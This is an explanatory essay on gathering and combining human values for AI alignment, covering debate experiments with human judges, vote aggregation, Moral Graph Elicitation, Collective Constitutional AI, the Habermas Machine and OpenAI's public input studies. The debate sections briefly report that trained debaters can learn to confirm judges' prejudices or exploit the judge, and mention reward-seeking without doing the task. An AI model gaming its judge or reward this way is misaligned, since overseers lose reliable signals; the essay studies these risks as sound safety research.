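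A rater who compares answers gets tired, and by the two-hundredth comparison she may click on whichever answer is longer. Her employer would record her choice as a preference for length. Shorter sessions help with fatigue, but she would still lack the medical knowledge to judge a malpractice case.

Irving and Askell explain hasty answers using psychology's distinction between Type 1 thinking, which is fast and relies on rules of thumb, and Type 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Direct questions mostly get Type 1 answers. Irving and Askell want a mixture of both types, since a quick feeling that something is wrong may be correct even when the person can't yet explain it.

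### Judging arguments instead of answering directly

Their remedy would be to ask a person whether she prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, rather than just which she prefers. Somebody then has to find the arguments, including those against the answer she likes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concentrates on debate, a method in which two AI systems find these arguments by arguing for opposite answers. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses.

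Suppose a woman asks two systems where to go on holiday and judges their debate. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The first has no reply, so Bali wins. The woman could follow this exchange without knowing anything about passport services, and she didn't need to hear every other argument about Bali. If the first system was good at debating and had a stronger objection, it would have used it, so its failure to raise one is evidence that there was none.

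Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. During training, the systems are rewarded for persuading the judge rather than for honesty. They should learn to tell the truth if she can spot a falsehood once somebody points it out, but they will learn to confirm her prejudices if she enjoys that. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to amplify a judge's qualities, good or bad, and suspect that it makes matters worse when her ability is below some threshold. In 2019 nobody knew whether most people were above that threshold.

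Machines at the time could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all three roles. They wanted social scientists to run the experiment because it requires no machine learning. The debaters need practice, since an honest debater can beat a clumsy liar but still lose to a skilled one. For the same reason, the experimenter has to ask whether the winning strategy is honest, not just count how often the truth wins.

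A suitable question for a debate experiment is hard to find. The experimenter has to know the true answer to score the result, but the judge must not know it, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge, who could otherwise answer alone, but they should not be able to write out a complete proof within the time limit, because then the debate would be unnecessary. The judge also needs some facts that she can check. If only the debaters have seen a coin land, she cannot learn from their arguments which side came up. Nervous pauses and other signs of lying must not give the answer away, since a machine would not show them. There have to be enough questions and participants for reliable statistics. If possible, the questions should also test a known bias and resemble those people will ask AI. Irving and Askell admit that no single experiment is likely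 to meet all these conditions.

They built a game that meets several. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen and say what is inside them, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that cannot be false. In one game, the honest player marks a dog's floppy ear and the liar calls part of it the pointed ear of a cat. The honest player replies that the cat's head would then have to be where the picture shows bricks. Each answer commits the liar to claims about a smaller area, until one pixel would expose him. The honest player won most of the informal games. But a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list as many details as possible, because people find it hard to invent things that fast.

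Irving and Askell also tried debates between an honest expert in theoretical computer science and one who lied, with a layperson as judge. In one, about whether two classes of computing problems called P and BPP are probably equal, the debaters wrote most of the exchange without involving the judge, to avoid revealing who was lying. She misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert could easily have corrected her but did not know what she was thinking. In the next debate, on quantum computers, the judge could ask questions throughout, and she and the people who later read the transcript all identified the honest expert. These debates show that a judge can fail because of how the experimenter set up the conversation, even when her reasoning is sound, but two informal debates prove very little about how often truth wins.

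### Selecting, training and combining judges

If ordinary people judge badly, a developer can look for people who judge well. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", modeled on the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's forecasting research who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions, and the improvement was still present one to two years later. Unlike a scientist who wants to describe people as they are, a developer can train its judges or stop using the bad ones. But the remaining judges would also look reliable if the developer had removed everyone who disagreed with it.

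Another possibility is to use several judges and count votes. According to a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, this helps if each judge is right more often than not and they err independently. When each of three judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If judges err independently and each is right with probability *p* = 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If *p* is 0.4, those figures fall to 35% and 29%. Voting therefore increases accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time, much as debate amplifies the judges' ability or lack of it. Voting also does little to correct a bias that all the judges share, because their errors are then not independent.

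### What human judges have achieved

Language models can now play the debaters, so researchers can test human judges in the arrangement that Irving and Askell had in mind. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model that argues for one assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time. Relying on a single adviser resembles ordinary chatbot use, where nobody contradicts a persuasive reply.

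Early results on debate were mixed, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiments, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

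Two later experiments recorded what people believed before they heard any arguments. The percentages in the table are correct answers.

| Questions and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

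The first two rows come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones, and could question the models during three rounds. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The single adviser raised the sceptics' accuracy by five points but lowered the other group's from 63% to 56%. It did the most damage when it contradicted judges who had been right, about half of whom gave up the correct answer.

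Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 participants, using ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed, which explains why the debate group began below the 50% they would have scored by guessing. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued in three turns of up to 100 words each, to keep people's attention. They argued simultaneously because earlier research had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

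The 16-point gain is statistically significant, but guessing could explain about half of it. If the debates had only made people unsure enough to guess, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 judges and the other group about 80, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The COVID-19 results are more convincing here because those judges began well above 50% and still improved, but they come from repeated judgments by a small number of people.

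Even after a debate, the judges of the science questions were wrong 42% of the time, so a developer who trained a model on their verdicts would often reward false answers. Combining judgments by simple majority vote raised accuracy to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Discussing the case after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Carro and colleagues could raise accuracy from 61% to 75% by keeping only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but that left just 28% of the judgments. The participants came from an online recruitment site, so it remains open whether a trained group could match Tetlock's forecasters.

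Developers would like to replace human judges with cheaper machines. Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges given human backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, higher than the study's human judges. Carro and colleagues found no general benefit from debate. When the models weren't told to hold particular beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so their scores are little evidence of how well they would judge questions too hard for them to answer.

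We can't tell from either experiment whether honesty is the winning strategy. The debaters followed instructions and had not practised against human judges, and a model trained for months to win might discover tricks that these models never tried. Debates with machine judges already provide some evidence of this. Carro and colleagues cite work in which training through debate made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In other work, though, debate training reduced a model's tendency to seek reward without doing the task properly.

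### Questions without an answer key

These accuracy figures all concern questions of fact. The experimenters could mark the answers because other people had already established whether masks work or supersonic aircraft existed. Suppose instead that a hundred judges hear a debate about whether the nurse's assistant should accept another evening shift, and twenty change their minds. No experimenter has a list of right answers that would show whether those twenty noticed something important or fell for a clever speech, just as nobody can say whether 77% or 41% is the correct level of support for ignoring age.

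Irving and Askell recognise the problem and would start with factual questions, then gradually move to questions about values. This assumes that people who judge factual arguments well also judge moral ones well, which they say experiments need to test. So far there is little evidence that good judgment carries over even from one factual question to another. When Carro and colleagues let people read a debate on one question and then tested them on a related one, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand, and was not significantly better than guessing.

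Sometimes people agree on part of the answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 CVs with names that sounded either white or African American, and the name affected how many replied. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people accept that the name should make no difference. Irving and Askell suggest adding a debate to such a task. If judges who hear the arguments pay less attention to the names, the debate has reduced an error, even though the experimenter can't mark any single decision as right. Researchers could similarly check whether a verdict stays the same when the question is reworded or the speakers change order. Passing such tests is necessary for good judgment but not sufficient, because a judge who would always sacrifice the elderly could also pass them.

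Moral disagreements are often partly factual. The judges in the nurse's case may differ only because some think another nurse could cover the shift, and a debate could settle that. When disagreement remains, Irving and Askell would sometimes have the machine say that it doesn't know. A developer can train it to do this for the kinds of questions that experiments show people judge badly.

### How many social scientists this work needs

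Critics of Irving and Askell's call have objected that it describes a few specialised jobs rather than a general need for social scientists. Whoever runs these experiments has to design studies with hundreds of participants, program them, analyse the data and understand enough machine learning to work with engineers. These are the skills of a quantitative cognitive scientist with a doctorate. One such scientist estimated a few years after the call that AI safety had at most two such openings a year. An anthropologist who relied on the paper's title could spend years preparing for a job that did not exist. One applicant for such a job at Google DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research with human participants.

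The objection is fair as career advice, and the paper's own focus on debate supports it. It is weaker as an argument about the research, because the number of vacancies depends on what employers will pay for, not on how much work there is to do. The experiments described above leave plenty undone. Nobody has yet shown that training improves human judges of AI debates, or found a good way to score those judges on moral questions.

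Employers also use these skills in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic study which values people express in conversations, and the company has opened some of its data to outside groups. Teams advising the British government on AI safety have reportedly included sociologists, who help figure out how laws and regulations would work in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has suggested using several judges in debates, and someone then has to test that proposal on people. Universities do much of this testing. Carro and colleagues' team came mostly from computing departments but included members of two neuroscience institutes.

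These examples show demand for people who can study human beings, in more kinds of work than the 2019 paper described. They do not show that the demand is large, and few of the jobs would suit someone without training in statistics or some knowledge of AI. The broader skills that the paper's title suggests are more useful for the surveys a developer might draw on, where it took interviews with refugees to discover that people did not know which state a question meant.

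## Combining the values of people who disagree

People still disagree when the questions are careful and the judges are good. A developer who wants one model for everybody has to turn many different answers into a single set of instructions, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the answers.

### How the rule decides the result

Suppose a developer is considering three policies for how its assistant should discuss religion. People score each policy from 0 to 10, and they fall into two camps.

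| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 60% of people | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Score from the other 40% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Average score | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Three rules applied to the same scores choose three different options. A wins a majority vote because 60% of people like it best. B wins if the scores are averaged (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8). C wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied people, because nobody scores it below 6.

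The rules differ in how far they require one person's scores to be comparable with another's. Majority voting uses only each person's own ranking, so it works even if one person's 9 can't be compared with someone else's. But it doesn't account for the fact that moving from A to B would lower the larger group's score by one point and raise the smaller group's by four.

Averaging takes this into account by assuming that a one-point step means the same to everybody. Moving from A to B then adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the average and subtracts 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so B wins. But if people in the smaller group simply tend to choose extreme numbers, and each of their steps reflects a third as much feeling, the gain shrinks to about 0.53, which is less than the 0.6 loss, and A wins.

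A rule that protects the least satisfied has to compare people's levels of satisfaction, so it requires knowing that a person who answers 5 really is worse off than a person who answers 6. Suppose the smaller camp marks everything harshly, and its scores should all be three points higher. The lowest scores for the three policies become 4, 8 and 6, so the rule now picks B. The averages all rise by 1.2, so their order doesn't change.

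Centring the scores to correct for harsh marking would also move the third rule's choice from C to B, so a developer could change the policy through a data analysis step that looks purely technical.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Two of these conditions are that no single person always gets their way and that the group's choice between A and B does not depend on what people think of C. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that a group needs more information than rankings. Scores and people's reasons are two kinds of further information.

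### How Moral Graph Elicitation works

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose Moral Graph Elicitation, a procedure that collects such reasons. They object to voting and averaging because values depend on context and because people learn. If some people have learned something that most have not, averaging discards it. The procedure has four parts.

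It begins with an interview in which a participant picks a difficult question that a user might ask ChatGPT, and a chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when answering. People often reply with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot then asks what good thing the rule protects, when they have made a similar choice, or whom they admire for choosing well. It also asks what they or that person paid attention to when choosing.

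The chatbot uses the answers to write a values card, a short statement of what the person attends to when choosing well in that kind of situation. The card lists only things that matter to the person for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open, but that would not go on the card. A quiet table where they can talk might. Cards are meant to be more precise than single words. Two people who both value honesty may get different cards if one attends to the strength of her evidence and the other to how a listener could misunderstand him. A program merges cards that would direct attention to exactly the same things.

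Next, participants compare cards from other people's interviews. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who used to choose by one card and now chooses by another. In one story, a parent used to focus on inspiring discipline but has found that igniting a child's curiosity covers everything she needs. The participant says whether the person in the story became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use a narrow definition, in which one card is wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the first card clarifies what was important about the second or balances it with other concerns.

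The researchers use the answers to build a moral graph, which shows which cards people judge wiser than others in a given context. Each card is a point, and an arrow runs from one card to another if participants broadly agree that the second is wiser. The researchers leave out an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way.

To find a winner for each context, they use PageRank, the method that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. With its usual settings, and leaving aside the overall scale, a card's score is

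score = 1 + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the cards that point to it)

If a card points to several others, it divides its score among them. Suppose three cards point to "igniting curiosity", which points to a fourth card about understanding the child's own reasons. The first three cards score 1 each. "Igniting curiosity" scores 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and the fourth card scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. The fourth card ranks highest although only one arrow points to it, because that arrow comes from a high-scoring card. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know, and then asking that person in turn.

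The method assumes that if people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say this seems to hold over one step but needs more research. The assumption matters because one weakly supported judgment near the top can decide which value wins.

### What the 500 participants said

OpenAI paid for the trial through a programme that chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people who matched the United States population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The third is about which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. Half the participants finished within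 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows.

Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own card beside two others, one that other participants had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89% said that their card had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this result as people endorsing the wiser card over their own, but people can consider their card's position fair without agreeing that the card ranked above it is better.

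The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's first report on the trial, also reports that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, with Republicans saying so more often than Democrats. About 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. These results are encouraging for the claim that making values explicit improves people, since that improvement is supposed to start with people stating their values and noticing conflicts. But participants were describing themselves straight after a pleasant conversation. Nobody tested whether their judgment or reasoning had changed, or compared them with people who had spent the 15 minutes thinking alone.

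In several cases, Republicans and Democrats in the trial wrote different cards but agreed that a third card was wiser than either. The institute argues that much apparent disagreement about values is disagreement about slogans. It criticises the World Values Survey for asking people whether we depend too much on science and too little on faith without asking the reasons for their answers.

This has some merit, but the interview may also remove real disagreement. In one published conversation, a woman began by writing that abortion is murder. The chatbot eventually offered her a card titled "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that it should do this only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist would violate her own faith. The chatbot assured her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's dealings with her, although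 the team's stated aim was one model for everybody. She accepted the card, again "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting it. The card left out her disagreement with people of other religions, so a count of agreement between cards would miss it.

The agreement is also about what a model should take into account, which leaves open much of what it should do. Two people can agree that ChatGPT should help the girl think critically about different views but disagree about whether it should give her the address of a clinic.

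### Whether "wiser" means more than popular

If people call the card they like best the wiser one, the moral graph only measures popularity. Klingefjord and colleagues offer one test of whether this happens. They used a language model to find 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. These women produced 20 different cards. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations (about 13). As the researchers added arrows from more participants, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked cards by direct votes.

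The two methods gave different results, at least in this case. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance. But the evidence is one card in one scenario, and most of the women with relevant experience had written something else. Part of the difference may also come from PageRank rather than from the word "wiser". PageRank gives extra weight to a card that beats highly ranked cards, and it would do the same if participants had only said which card they preferred.

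The stories might also sway people, as Klingefjord and colleagues accept, because GPT-4 writes them to make the change from one card to the other look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A better experiment would give half the participants a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally good story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most people in both halves said that the person had become wiser, they would be judging the writing rather than the values. A third group could say only which card they prefer, and comparing their answers with the others' would show how much the word "wiser" affects people's choices.

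Each arrow also received few votes. The 500 people judged three stories each, casting 1,500 votes in total, so 100 arrows can have averaged at most 15 votes each. In the team's first report, only 2 of the 71 arrows with enough votes to consider failed because people disagreed about the direction. Such small groups can easily miss a substantial minority, even though this result looks like strong consensus.

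The researchers also mixed cards from a participant's own scenario with cards from the other two, and asked the participant which were wise to apply. People chose 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the rest. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards carry over well to new situations. But the percentages would also be similar if the cards were too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The researchers criticize other methods for being too general in this way.

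### Finding or writing something both camps accept

Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, is one of the methods they criticise. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and Anthropic then favoured statements with support in every group. A simple version of this rule multiplies the shares that agree:

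support = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

If 95% of one group and 35% of the other agree with a statement, its support is 0.95 × 0.35, or 0.33. A statement that 60% of each group accepts gets 0.36 and wins, even though fewer people agree with it overall if the groups are the same size. Favoring statements that both groups accept is often called bridging. For the three policies on religion, the result would depend on how highly people must score a policy before they click "agree". If they accept any policy they score at 5 or more, B and C tie. If they need a 6, only C is left.

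The statements that win broad agreement tend to be vague, because people can accept a vague statement for different reasons. Klingefjord and colleagues list some examples, such as that the AI should be fun and should always do the right thing. They also repeated the Polis exercise with two new samples of 300 Americans, and participants rated the team's own procedure higher than Polis on every legitimacy question that the team compared. But the team was testing a rival to its own method, and people are likely to enjoy 15 minutes with a chatbot that asks about their lives more than a list of strangers' comments.

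Anthropic, however, did train a model on the public's list, and compared it with a model that differed only in using the company's own principles. About half of the ideas in the public's list were also in the company's, but the public's list gave more weight to objectivity and accessibility. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, including age and disability.

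The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements instead of choosing among ones people have written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. The members then criticise the selected statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft and select a revised version in the same way.

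Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after deliberation. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than the minority's share of the group.

The voting rule compares options two at a time, so faced with policies A, B and C, it would choose A, which 60% of people prefer to either alternative. The extra weight must therefore come from the drafting, since a language model can suggest a fourth policy that both camps would score at 8. When no such policy exists, the model can still write a sentence that both camps would sign, but somebody else then has to decide what the sentence requires. The system also does not check facts, so a group can converge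 on a false statement.

### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's existing rules for its models, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

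The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. It compares people's rankings with one model's interpretation of a text that can be read in several ways. That interpretation may have matched people's rankings partly because OpenAI had trained the model on data about human preferences. Participants also judged each request separately, without having to weigh, for example, more permissive rules about erotica against the safety of children.

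OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the material and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher could not read answers from a million people. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants to check whether it had understood their views.

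OpenAI decided which changes to make. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that the assistant may produce political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more political content tailored to particular people, and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI turned down the first change, which it thought could enable individual targeting on a large scale, and postponed the second. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits campaign messages aimed at individuals or segments of voters, even when a human reviews them first.

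The refusal on political targeting is defensible, because someone ranking four answers to one request cannot see what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. The refusal also shows the limits of the public's role. OpenAI says that the higher a rule ranks in the Model Spec's order of authority, the less likely the company is to change it in response to public input.

| Procedure | Participants | How it combined their views | Change to a working system |
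|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 people in the US | "Wiser" votes, ranked by PageRank | None when the paper appeared; the team was training a first model |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 people in the US | Support in every opinion group | An experimental model, and later a principle on disability rights for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's public input | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Proposals from shared preferences, then company review | Clarified wording in the Model Spec |
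| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people in Britain | Drafts chosen by predicted rankings | None; it produces statements for groups |

All the changes to working systems were small. There was little to change where the public agreed with the company, and the company could refuse to make changes where they disagreed on something important.

### Asking for criteria as well as rankings

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a successor to OpenAI's study, tries to record why people prefer an answer. It uses data from the same 1,000 or so participants. After ranking the answers to a request, they rated six criteria that a good answer might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After the data were cleaned, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained.

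To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it satisfies. Each counts for

weight = mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

and they divide the total by the highest possible score. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 has the same weight as one that a single person rated at 10, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. By using mean ratings, they assume, like anyone who averages scores, that one person's 5 is worth another person's 5.

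The formula also gives the researchers' criteria more weight than the participants' own. Only the participant who wrote a criterion saw and rated it. About 17 people worked on each request, so a criterion from the researchers can count about twice as much as a participant's with the same rating. On Polis, by contrast, a good suggestion from one person could get hundreds of votes.

Hitzig and colleagues also released a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how he can legally avoid hiring them. Some criteria in the full version call for the assistant to state a moral objection, while another calls for it to stay neutral and not scold him. The short version includes none of these. Its criteria call for the assistant to warn him about the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention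 the business advantages of women in leadership, and not encourage advertising for men only. These criteria describe a reasonable answer, but they leave out the question that divided people, which was whether the assistant should object morally. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

They then tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom were new, using fresh answers to 140 of the requests. Given two answers, an individual preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the whole group's average ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. So a score can describe a group fairly well and still often be wrong about an individual user. The data are public, and Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to examine models,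 not as new rules for them.

### Letting the system vary instead

An alternative is to give each camp its own policy. If the larger camp in the example gets policy A and the smaller camp gets C, the average rises to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.8. This is higher than under any single policy, and nobody is worse off than under C. Russell's plan to model each person separately would go further, and even Klingefjord and colleagues suggest separate models when "wiser" votes form a cycle and leave no winner.

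OpenAI's Model Spec already works partly in this way, since users and developers can override its defaults. The assistant may adjust its tone or style to what a user seems to want, but it changes its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks. OpenAI has also raised the possibility of several sets of defaults that reflect different value systems. Developers would need data from many communities to build them, such as the multilingual and culturally diverse Community Alignment dataset (2025) by Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

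Adapting answers to each user's values works best when an answer affects only that user. The manager who doesn't want to hire women would be pleased with an assistant that shared his values, but the women who apply would be harmed. A self-driving car can't just apply its passenger's values to a crash that kills someone else. If the nurse and her manager each have an assistant, both assistants can serve their users perfectly while the dispute over who will cover the ward continues. The Meaning Alignment Institute makes this objection about competition in general, arguing that models that only carry out their users' intentions will intensify races to the bottom in marketing and geopolitics.

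Somebody therefore has to decide which matters may vary, and that decision still needs a rule for combining people's values. Many people would let a user choose a rude assistant but not one that helps with discrimination. They will disagree about the cases in between, such as whether a religious community may have an assistant that refuses to discuss divorce.

Communities are also hard to use as units, both because people within a country differ so much and because one person can belong to several communities. A woman who belongs to a strict religious community and to a university may want different answers on different days. If the developer assigns her to a community based on where she lives, she may get answers that reflect the values of neighbours she is trying to get away from. Letting her choose avoids this, but many people will never open the settings, so they will still get the community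 the developer assigned by default.

### Who is asked and who sets the questions

All of these procedures leave out most of the people whom AI systems affect. The moral graph comes from Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it is unknown whether the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Kenyans who read English easily are probably more educated than their neighbours and may use AI more. Patients whose care depends on a hospital's AI assistant are also unlikely to be in any sample.

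A representative sample solves part of the problem by giving groups roughly their proper share of votes, but it can miss rare experiences altogether. If 1 person in 1,000 has some illness, the chance that a sample of 500 includes anyone who has it is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). PageRank can raise the card of a small group with relevant experience only if someone from that group was in the sample to write it. A developer can recruit such people deliberately, but must then decide beforehand whose experience is relevant, which Klingefjord and colleagues hoped to avoid.

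Whoever writes the questions also has a lot of influence. Participants in the moral graph trial chose among three scenarios, and OpenAI selected every request that its participants reviewed. The Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a public exercise in June 2023 that gave participants more freedom. They compared pairs of statements about what would make AI safe and could add their own concerns. OpenAI had agreed to listen to the results but had not agreed to be bound by them.

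Small workshops give participants much more control over the subject. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues asked 12 people who used language models as research assistants to keep diaries for two weeks of moments when the model's response did not fit the situation. In four workshops of about three hours, the participants then discussed which values had been at risk and designed ways for users to respond, using pictures, buttons and sliders. They named values such as research integrity and sustainability, but they experienced most problems as unexpected responses and as breakdowns in a task or a social exchange rather than as violations of an abstract principle.

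Some workshop participants wanted to adjust the model or understand it better. Others saw deliberately not using it as a way to act on their values. A survey in which people rank four answers cannot record that view, because it has no option for people who think the assistant should not be answering. The workshops had only 12 participants, recruited through the researchers' academic networks, so they can't show how common this view is, but they do show that the next large survey needs a fifth option for people who hold it.

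## Tracking values that change, including those that AI changes

A survey, a moral graph or a set of rankings records what people value at one moment. A developer who trains a model on that record needs to know how soon it will be out of date and whether the model will change the people it learned from. A system that talks to millions of users every day will almost certainly have some effect on them.

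### How stable people's values are

Value change is a lasting shift in what a person or population values, whatever the cause. Ordinary fluctuation is easy to mistake for it. Suppose a man rates tradition 4 one year and 6 two years later. His values may have changed, or he may have given the second answer in the week of his father's funeral. If he answers 6 again in a third interview, his values have probably changed, while a 4 suggests that the funeral explains the second answer.

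Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied this reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed panels of Americans three times each between 2006 and 2014. If people keep revising their views, their latest answer should predict the next one better than an older answer does. If their views are settled and their answers just vary a little each time, both should predict it about equally well. The results were mixed but fitted settled views better. Most of the change was short-lived or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and on prominent public issues.

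Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) found in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that people's values changed more if they had gone through more life-changing events. Once the researchers took those events into account, age made only a marginal difference. But the events may not have caused the changes, since someone whose values are already shifting may be more likely to emigrate or get divorced. The changes also followed Schwartz's circle. When one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values tended to rise slightly and opposing ones to fall. A machine that learns that a new father cares more about security than he used to could therefore guess that he now cares less about excitement, and ask him if that's true.

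Bardi and Goodwin (2011), in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, propose that people's values can change automatically or through deliberate effort, and that five things help: priming, adaptation, identification, consistency maintenance and direct persuasion. A nurse who moves to a new ward might encounter all five. Posters about patient safety keep that value in her mind (priming), she gets used to the ward's routines (adaptation), and she comes to admire a senior colleague (identification). She notices that she tells patients to rest but never takes a break herself (consistency maintenance), and a union representative argues with her about overtime (direct persuasion). Russell's hope that people will improve by stating their values relies mainly on consistency maintenance, but a chatbot could use any of the five.

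A population's values can change without anyone changing their mind, because young people with different values replace older people who die. Suppose 30% of the oldest adults and 70% of the youngest accept some practice. If young people replace the oldest tenth of the adult population over several years, national acceptance rises by 0.1 × 40 = 4 percentage points. If acceptance rose by 10 points in total, this replacement would account for 40% of the change. An AI's model of one person may therefore stay accurate for years while its model of her country goes out of date.

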